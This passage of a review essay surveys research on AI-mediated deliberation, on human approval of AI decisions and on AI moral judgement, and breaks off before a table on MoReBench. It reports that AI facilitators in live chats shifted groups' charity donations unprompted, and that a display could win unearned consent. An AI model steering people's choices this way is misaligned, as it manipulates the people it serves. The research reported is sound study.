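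### Mapping opinions

An early approach was to find agreement that already existed. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes Polis as an open-source tool that identifies clusters of agreement across large groups. Participants post short statements and vote on each other's. The program groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which they agree on. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese programme for public participation, has used Polis to inform government action.

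Suppose 100 residents are split into a group of 70 and a group of 30. Closing a street to cars is supported by 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one, or 66 people. Safer crossings are supported by 60% of each group, or 60 people. The closure wins a simple count, but a map of the groups shows that only the crossings have majority support in both.

Polis can't find points of agreement between groups if nobody proposes them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that tools like it also make little use of the reasons people give. A language model can read those reasons and write a compromise that no participant has thought of.

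### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system to do this at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works like a mediator who meets each side in private and then makes a proposal. A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and takes about 15 minutes over it:

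1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using the same voting rule as Habermolt, and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners.
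5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and each writes a critique of the one that comes top.
6. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The simulated election favours statements that few people love but most can accept. Suppose the machine has three drafts: lower the voting age (L), keep it as it is (K), or lower it for local elections only (M).

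| Members | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | L, M, K |
| Cal and Dee | K, M, L |
| Eve | M, L, K |

M beats both L and K by three votes to two, so it wins, although only Eve ranks it first. If Eve had ranked L first, L would have won however much Cal and Dee disliked it. The voting rule alone therefore gives a minority no protection against a firm majority. The designers could have chosen another rule. Several were tested in an earlier version of the machine, including one that depends only on the least satisfied member.

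The machine optimises for predicted approval. It does not check facts, so a group with mistaken opinions may get a mistaken statement. The predictions can also be unfair. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write non-standard English, in which case the simulated election would misrepresent their votes.

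### Shared wording

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. Mediators were trained and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but participants still agreed with them more after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view.

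The result shows that a machine can also find words a group can share, but it doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator, because the human mediators were amateurs. The machine took seconds while the people took minutes, and it used a 2022 language model far weaker than today's.

Participants' critiques also improved the statements. Across three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. To check whether people just favoured the statement they saw last, the researchers ran another test in which all participants wrote critiques but one version of the machine ignored the critiques. Participants ranked statements higher when the machine had used their critiques.

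The critiques gave minority opinions more weight in the group's statement. The researchers measured where each text lay between a clear "yes" and a clear "no" to the question, and estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the statement. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the original statements and 36% in the revised ones.

Participants' own opinions tended to move towards the majority, even though the text can give a minority generous space. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%.

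### Changing minds

Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their positions before and after the discussions. They measured a group's agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. On average, agreement rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions.

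The change was modest, but groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed none, so the mediation seems to have had an effect that exposure to other views did not. However, when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, its members' views converged to a similar degree, so having a common position drafted may matter more than whether a person or a machine drafts it.

Participants' reports suggest that many found better words for a view they already held. After 60% of discussions, people said their view had not changed. After 67%, they said the group's final statement expressed their view better than what they had first written. People must have said both in at least 27% of cases.

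The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity, region and other traits. In three weekly one-hour sessions, small groups used the machine to discuss the same nine questions. On five of them, opinion moved in a consistent direction across the groups. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

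The machine may have pushed people in these directions, although the researchers found no clear link between the slant of its statements and the way opinions moved. All the groups used the machine, so we can't tell how far ordinary discussion would have changed their views. The assembly also had no expert witnesses, who take up much of the time in a normal citizens' assembly.

AI can also improve conversations between people who disagree. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in each divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express their views, although their positions on policy stayed the same.

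### A facilitator in live discussion

Users of the Habermas Machine never talk to each other, as people do in most public meetings. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested AI facilitators in live text chats, with 879 people in groups of three. In each round, a group had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, and each member then proposed a division alone. The researchers gave away $7,200, and groups whose members agreed more had more influence over where it went.

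In the larger of the two studies, each of 225 groups had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that asked questions and challenged hasty agreement. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. The typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion, which left little room for improvement. A harder task might have given a different result.

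Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made sure everyone was heard, but the three members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than without one. People also sent slightly fewer messages, 14 per round instead of 15. In the smaller study, which compared models from three companies, Google's model wrote about 539 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. Participants preferred the two models that wrote the most.

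The facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one, than with no facilitator. Nobody had told the facilitators to favour or oppose any charity. Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the facilitators kept repeating participants' suggestions, which gave unusual ones extra weight. This part of the analysis was exploratory. A human chair who sums up a meeting can steer it too. Still, a council that asked only whether people liked the process and whether they agreed would have missed the effect.

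### Accepting a loss

On many public questions, some people will lose however good the discussion is. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for their willingness to accept the result as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could increase losers' consent by showing losers the experiences behind other people's views.

The 181 participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first spoken to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen separately, saw a display that arranged interviewees by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. These participants had to look at three people with different views, and could hear them describe relevant experiences in their own voices. Everyone then learned that the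 decision had gone against them.

The display raised people's trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and their understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77 (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Its effect on their willingness to abide by the result was about half as large and less certain, and it had no clear effect on their support for the policies. People can apparently trust a decision more without agreeing with it more.

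People who did the interview felt more heard, but the display raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations, a quarter of its effect on people who had not done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested in the process, so losing hurt more. If so, a city that asks residents for long, personal contributions may make it harder for them to accept a decision that goes against them.

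The experiment measured perceived legitimacy, and its design shows how much that can differ from actual legitimacy. The researchers made every participant lose by choosing which interviewees each one saw, so that the crowd appeared to oppose that participant's view. The display increased trust in a vote whose result they had fixed in advance. This was a reasonable way to study losing, but a government could use the same display to win consent it had not earned. The participants also had nothing to comply with, since no law changed, whereas the supporters of Aarau's bee project lost a real vote over money.

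### Who would take part?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people chosen to match the German adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The descriptions attributed three of the tasks, chosen at random, to AI and the other three to people. When AI did the task, respondents were about 0.15 standard deviations less willing to join the discussion and expected its quality to be about 0.22 standard deviations lower.

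These average effects are small but varied a lot between people. Those who saw AI as beneficial and not very risky treated the two kinds of discussion much the same, while sceptics were put off. Respondents particularly disliked having AI summarise and organise arguments, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does, but did not mind it checking facts.

The Germans were responding to descriptions, and trying such a system might change their minds. The British participants had already agreed to take part in a paid study and knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, so their approval is weak evidence of what people who would stay away think. A public body that uses AI to run a discussion risks attracting mainly people who like AI, who might then reach an agreement that the sceptics had no part in.

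### The case for machine mediation

Defenders mainly want to let more people take part. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members and need trained staff, whereas a language model can read thousands of contributions at little extra cost. Such a model can also help people who struggle with official language. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a project that found that more than 90% of the sentences it examined in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying.

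Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help people reflect and exchange reasons without drawing conclusions for them, and would keep language models at a distance from formal decisions. The Habermas Machine can fit that role. Like a human mediator, it drafts proposals that participants can criticise or reject. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues describe its statements as proposals for people to approve or refuse. They add that common ground need not mean full agreement, because a statement can record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another.

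The right to reject a statement protects people much better in a group of five who remember what they wrote than in a group of a thousand. To make larger discussions easier to check, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. But if a tenth of the residents share an unpopular concern and one of them sits at each table, every table's statement could leave that concern out, and it would disappear in the first round. Organisers could prevent this by passing on each table's objections along with its statement.

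### The case against

Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine has a narrow picture of democracy built into it, one that overrates agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people's role to producing and rating opinions. On this view, deliberation means that people give each other reasons and answer them, whereas someone can approve a machine's statement without having had to answer anyone.

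People may be franker in private mediation because nobody can judge them. But Tessler and colleagues accept that it gives participants less chance to build trust and empathy, which may make an agreement harder to carry out. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Neighbours who must go on sharing a street probably need to meet, while 1,000 people commenting on a bus plan may not.

Vague wording can also hide a conflict. Tessler and colleagues warn that a machine seeking approval from a large group might write short, bland statements. In Weinberg's example of a public consultation on healthcare, people are split between rural clinics and urban hospitals, but an AI summary reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Weinberg proposes showing people how the system categorised their contributions and letting them report mistakes. Even a statement that everyone has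 read can hide a conflict, as Boston's unanimously approved goals for school start times did.

Participants may not be honest either. The machine relies on people writing what they really think, which is plausible in a paid study with nothing at stake. If its statement were used to set a budget, a residents' association could tell its members to overstate their demands. Tessler and colleagues say it is hard to predict how such tactics would affect the result.

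An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, calls the Habermas Machine "something genuinely new" but objects to the theory of politics behind such tools. It argues that people take part in politics as members of groups that have conflicting interests and repeatedly compete for power. The losers keep to the rules because they can bargain and may win later. Parties, unions and campaign groups make this possible because they last for years, while a group that meets for an hour cannot offer its losers another chance.

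Both sides of this dispute cite the long public argument over how to allocate kidneys in the United States. Tessler and colleagues say that consultation led to a fairer formula, and that its only serious limitation was taking 20 years. According to the essay, the process took a decade, and the long argument helped make the compromise possible. Doctors, patients and donors' families had to keep dealing with each other, which gave them enough common purpose to accept a result that few of them thought ideal.

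A machine could surely have shortened the drafting, but it is much less clear that surgeons and patients would have kept to a compromise they had reached in a month. The Habermas Machine's participants signed statements that committed them to nothing, so their approval doesn't show whether people would keep to a compromise reached so quickly. A better test would be to let a housing association or a school board use the machine to write a rule for itself, and see whether the members who disliked the rule still followed it a year later.

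## Does a person in the loop make decisions better?

The groups that used the Habermas Machine could reject any statement it wrote. Public bodies rely on the same power when they put a human in the loop. For example, a judge sees a risk score before setting bail, or a caseworker signs off on a decision to refuse a benefit claim. This protects people only if the person in the loop accepts the machine's good answers and rejects its bad ones. Researchers have tested how well people do this in hundreds of experiments.

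### Better than people, worse than machines

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They looked for synergy, meaning that a person and a machine together do better than the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. An organisation that cared only about measured performance would therefore, on average, have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

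The loss was larger, at 0.27, when people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do when granting bail or shortlisting applicants. When they created something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain of 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

It mattered even more who was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the machine was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, and two of them show the pattern:

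| Task | Machine alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, having a person approve a machine's decisions works worst on tasks the machine does better than people, which are the tasks where a public body has most reason to buy one. Approval would also work worse in more places as machines overtake people at more tasks.

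In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces that loss to 0.20. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which are slow to appear, so many of the systems in it are probably well behind today's.

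Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. That fits the idea of dividing the work between them, rather than having a person approve the machine's decisions, since an approver repeats the machine's whole task. But the researchers did not set out to test this, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

### How an approver can lower accuracy

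Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases. An approver overrides it in 20 cases, correcting 5 errors and replacing 15 right answers with wrong ones. That leaves 80 right, 10 fewer than the machine alone, even though the approver caught half of the machine's errors and let five sixths of its right answers stand.

A short formula shows why:

accuracy with approver = *a* − *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

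Here *a* is the machine's accuracy, *s* is the share of its right answers that the approver spoils, and *c* is the share of its errors that the approver corrects. The approver raises accuracy only when:

*c* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If a machine is right 90% of the time, an approver improves its decisions only if they are more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. In the example, the approver is only three times as likely (50% against about 17%). If the machine is right 99% of the time, the approver has to be more than 99 times as likely. An approver who caught all of that machine's errors but also overturned 2% of its right answers would make its decisions worse overall.

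The formula weights all mistakes equally, but missing a child at risk does far more harm than making an unnecessary visit. If the person corrects mistakes of the first kind and introduces mistakes of the second, 80 right answers may be better than 90.

Real approvers often behave like the one in the example. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the risk of rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases. People took its advice only 34% of the time when it rightly contradicted their judgement, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong to contradict them.

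For every 100 cases, this works out roughly as follows:

| | Cases | AI's answer accepted | AI's answer refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person disagrees | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| AI wrong, person disagrees | 13 | 3 | 10 |

People rejected the AI's answer 24 times and were wrong in 14 of those cases, which lowered accuracy from 77% to about 73%. In about 10 other cases, the AI and the person made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to alert anyone.

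People who discuss human oversight usually worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it. That accounts for only about 3 of the 100 cases here, and refusing good advice was much more common. If an agency tried to prevent automation bias by telling staff to override the machine more often, and they could not tell good advice from bad, its decisions would probably get worse.

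### Learning when to trust the machine

People might get better at working with AI if they learned the correct answer after each decision. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten gave participants the correct answers as they went along. Results with this feedback showed a small average gain of 0.12, and those without it showed an average loss of 0.17, but neither average was clearly different from zero.

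The contrast was sharper where the AI explained its advice, with a gain of 0.30 when people also got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. Explanations may help people who can check how often such explanations turn out to be right, and otherwise just make the advice more persuasive. The evidence is tentative because none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others.

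People who make public decisions often can't get this feedback. A recruiter never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, and a caseworker may not hear what became of a family that nobody visited. An approver in such a job could work for years without getting better at spotting the machine's mistakes.

It may also help to let people question the machine. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Alone, people got 55.5% right. Talking to a model that scored 71% raised their results by about 24 percentage points, to above the model's own score. Even a model that scored 39% raised them by about 16 points, and people improved on questions that the model could not answer alone. People who were better at working out what information the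 model had gained more from it, although they were no better at solving problems by themselves.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an experiment in which people got advice and an explanation but could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different tasks, so conversation may not explain all of the difference between their results. Still, an approver who sees only a recommendation and two buttons cannot reply either. Giving every approver time for a conversation would use up much of what a benefits office hoped to save.

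### Errors that do not coincide

A person can improve a machine's decisions even when the machine performs better alone, provided the two tend to make different mistakes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) describe a simple way to use these differences in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and a machine judge each case without seeing each other's answer. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

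Suppose each case has two possible answers, people are right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, and their errors are unrelated. The method gets a case right if the first person and the machine are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one:

accuracy = *h* × *m* + *h* × (1 − *m*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *m* × *h*

| People | Machine | Combined |
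|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 93% |
| 70% | 95% | 89% |

In the first two rows, the combination does better than either a person or the machine alone. In the last row, the machine is so much better than the people that adding them makes the result worse. The figures depend on the judges' errors being unrelated. If all three judges made the same mistakes, the result in the first row would stay at 80%.

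*Beyond AI advice* uses existing decisions to simulate this method and compares it with ordinary advice. The method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, twice as often as people who had to give up their own first answer. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. By the rounded figures above, the overall gain brings average accuracy back to about 77%, the same as the AI alone, although the method beat the AI in some datasets. It also takes more human work, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person.

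Medical diagnosis offers better evidence of synergy. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined the answers of doctors and five language models to more than 2,000 written cases. Each doctor or model ranked possible diagnoses by likelihood. A program gave the first diagnosis on each list one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. It weighted the points by how accurate that doctor or model had been on other cases, then added them up for each diagnosis. For example, if the weights are equal, a doctor ranks pneumonia first, and two models rank it second, one behind asthma and the other behind heart failure, then pneumonia wins with two points to one each for the others.

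Mixed groups did better than doctors alone or models alone. The five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, yet adding a single doctor to a model still improved the result. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor named it in 30–38% of cases. When doctors and models were both wrong, they tended to give different wrong answers, so errors were less likely than correct diagnoses to build up support when the answers were combined.

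The doctors in this study never saw the models' answers, so they couldn't approve or overrule them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model to consult and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The two studies used different cases and measures, but together they suggest that doctors know things the models miss, and that doctors who decide what to take from a model leave much of its useful information unused.

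Pooling has limits too. The models in the diagnosis study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may leave less for a doctor to add. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found that adding human experts improved teams of language models, even though the models were better than the experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies. The improvement was reliable only when the program gave more weight to confident answers. The researchers also accept that a person has nothing to add to a machine that is never wrong. Since no member of a pool makes the final decision, a public body that used one would still have to name somebody to answer for the result.

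### A bail score in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from a test of a risk score in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. The risk score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the prediction into a recommendation. For each of 1,891 first arrests, a random draw determined whether the judge saw the recommendation.

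The researchers couldn't count the judge's mistakes directly, because when a judge demands bail, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved without it. Random assignment solves part of this problem, because the cases with and without the score should include about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases two more of those people in every hundred after seeing the score, the judge must be demanding needless bail from two fewer.

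Seeing the score made the judge agree with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often, but it did not make the decisions clearly more or less accurate. With or without the score, the judge went against the recommendation in roughly 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient.

No defendant's case was decided by the score alone, so the researchers estimated what would have happened by working out the best and worst possible results for cases where the outcome was unknown. Despite this uncertainty, they found that the score alone would have led to more needless bail than the judge's own decisions. The score showed no clear advantage in identifying people who went on to commit new crimes.

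Whether the judge does better than the score alone depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the judge is clearly preferable if needless bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime. At lower ratios, the data don't show which is better. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the score alone was never clearly preferable.

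This case doesn't fit the laboratory pattern, in which people who are better than the machine usually gain from its help. The score may have added little because the judge already knew the few facts in it and much else besides. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older language model, which was also harsher than the judge. We can infer little from this about how a current model would do with the whole case file.

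### Biased advice in hiring and lending

People who approve a machine's advice also have to catch unfair advice, which may look reasonable in any single case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this for the European Commission with 1,411 people who work in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire for a task adding up numbers or to lend money to. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums or paid back more.

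About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third got advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and the rest got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the biased one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one, and they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the biased AI still turned choices against women and Italians. People deciding alone had slightly favoured women, while those with the biased AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality.

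Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the result to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias. This aversion did not protect the applicants. To protect women, participants would have had to reject mainly the advice that was based on gender, but they seem to have discounted good and bad advice alike. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. That claim is weaker, because people's stated preferences influenced their choices about as much when they had no AI.

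In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, and data that would show decision-makers their own possible biases.

People deferred to AI far more in an experiment at the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to shortlist candidates for 16 kinds of job. When participants had no AI, or one with no racial preference, they chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one race, they went along with it up to 90% of the time.

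The two experiments probably had different results largely because of their candidates. The Commission's applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave people their own reasons to disagree with the AI. When candidates were equally good, following the AI seemed harmless, and a biased recommendation could pass for a reasonable way to break a tie. This may not even be automation bias by the strict definition, since nothing in the candidates' qualifications contradicted the advice. A reviewer who compares a thousand recommendations can find such a bias much more easily than an approver who sees one vacancy at a time.

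### Approval as a cover for bad systems

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a person's approval can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The requirement then makes a faulty or controversial system look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts blame to the caseworker, who had little time to find the mistake, because the supplier can say that its program only advises and the agency can say that a person made the decision.

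Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then review and approve the agency's case.

The experiments support much of this, but not the idea that people add nothing. In Dane County, replacing the judge with the score would have led to more needless bail. This is compatible with Green's proposal to require evidence about each system, since that evidence would have revealed the problem. An agency could collect such evidence by mixing cases with known answers into its approvers' work and measuring how many of the machine's errors they correct and how many of its right answers they overturn. If the approvers do poorly, the agency can change their job or decide not to use the system. There may also be reasons other than accuracy to require a person, but an agency relying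 on those reasons shouldn't present the approver as a safeguard against error.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, also says that oversight must be more than a formality. In its 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions, it recommends that reviewers understand the system well enough to question it, have the authority to change its decisions, and get the time and training to do so. Clerks who must write a justification whenever they reject the machine's advice, but not when they follow it, have only formal authority to change its decisions.

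### Decisions without an answer key

All the accuracy figures above depend on somebody knowing the right answer. A panel of doctors had settled the diagnoses, and later events showed which of the released defendants committed new crimes. Even the conversation experiment, which included questions on moral reasoning, marked answers as right or wrong. But there is no answer key for how many needless bail orders are worth one prevented crime. People often override machines wrongly, and machines have succeeded at diagnosis, but both facts are poor evidence of how well either would make that trade-off.

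The Commission's experiment shows how a measure of success can leave out what matters. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, including the biased one. Judged by earnings, a recruiter who refused to discriminate would have looked less competent than one who did. More data on sums and loan repayments could not have settled whether the refusal was worth the lost earnings.

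The experiments show that a person's signature on a decision is not evidence that they exercised moral judgement. An approver who can't reliably notice a wrong diagnosis or a biased shortlist is unlikely to notice that the formula behind it weights people unfairly. Even if they noticed, most approvers could only reject individual recommendations, not change the rule. For example, a caseworker who signs a child-protection program's recommendations applies its threshold hundreds of times a year without having chosen it.

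## Are machines worse than people at moral judgement?

Some defenders of human authority, such as the economist Ajay Agrawal, hold that only people can weigh values against each other. Whether that's true depends on what moral judgement involves. A caseworker who reads a neighbour's report about a child left alone in the evenings has to notice the facts that matter, such as the child's age, and ignore those that don't, such as an untidy front garden. The caseworker must then weigh the child's safety against the harm an investigation does to the family, and reach a verdict that a reasonable person could defend. Somebody has to answer for that verdict afterwards. Experiments can compare how well people and machines notice relevant facts, weigh values and reach verdicts, but they can't show who should be answerable.

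Moral questions rarely have an agreed answer to score against, so researchers use substitutes. They ask people which answers they prefer, compare answers with lists written by experts, or look for faults that nobody would defend, such as a verdict that changes when the order of the options is switched.

### Answers that people prefer

Early evidence favoured the machines. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, one came from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, and the other from a student on an introductory philosophy course. The raters, who did not know that a machine had written any of them, preferred GPT-4's on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. The researchers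 had picked the best of the students' answers, but the questions were not hard. One was about robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and a student may know why that is wrong but explain it clumsily.

A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style, but that can't be the whole explanation. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4 with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate and used only dilemmas published after GPT-4's release. Raters found the advice from both about equally useful, and when they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics,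 and the experts who had to choose also picked GPT-4's advice slightly more often, though that could be chance.

Danica Dillion and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that people rated the advice of a later model, GPT-4o, above Appiah's. Meincke and colleagues point out that the model may have been trained on some of the columns in that study.

These models have since been superseded, and current ones are probably no less persuasive. But approval of a model's advice is weak evidence of good judgement, because fluent advice can be wrong. If anything, the results suggest that a public body couldn't detect a machine's poor moral judgement just by reading its explanations.

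### Facts that nobody has highlighted

A caseworker has to work out which facts in a file matter. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 studies that tested language models' moral abilities and found that almost all used cases in which somebody had already picked out the important facts. Only one gave models raw information to sift, and only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information.

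Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, measured how much this preparation helps. They first gave 12 published cases to lay people and to six models from 2024 and early 2025. Raters then compared pairs of answers on five criteria: identifying the relevant facts, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and spotting missing information. No model did worse than the lay people on any criterion.

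The researchers then prepared 12 new cases from unpublished stories, removing morally loaded words and leaving the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time three of the six models did worse than lay people at noticing what mattered, and two did worse at weighing it. None did worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

The gap was moderate. The researchers estimated that raters would prefer the weakest model's answer to a lay person's about 41% of the time on noticing, where 50% would be a tie. The people also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. Newer models may have closed the gap, but this test is closer than the others to a caseworker's job.

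Professional moral philosophers also answered the new cases, and raters judged their answers no better than lay people's on any of the five questions. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with such cases, or lay raters can't recognise when it does, in which case their ratings of the machines are doubtful too.

### The dispute over MoReBench

When experts set out in advance what a good answer should contain, the result depends less on raters' taste. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts in moral philosophy write scoring lists for 1,000 dilemmas. Some are everyday problems, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Others put an AI in charge of, for example, scarce medicine for sick children. The lists contain 23,018 criteria, each weighted from −3 to +3, and a language model checks which of them an answer meets.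 Leading models looked weak on this test, typically scoring between 60 and 75 out of 100 in a later analysis.

That analysis, by Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argues that the test is unfair. An essay can't mention everything, and a writer who leaves a point out may still know it. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' own task of writing a scoring list, and checked how much of the experts' content appeared in the models' lists. These are the results for 100 dilemmas:

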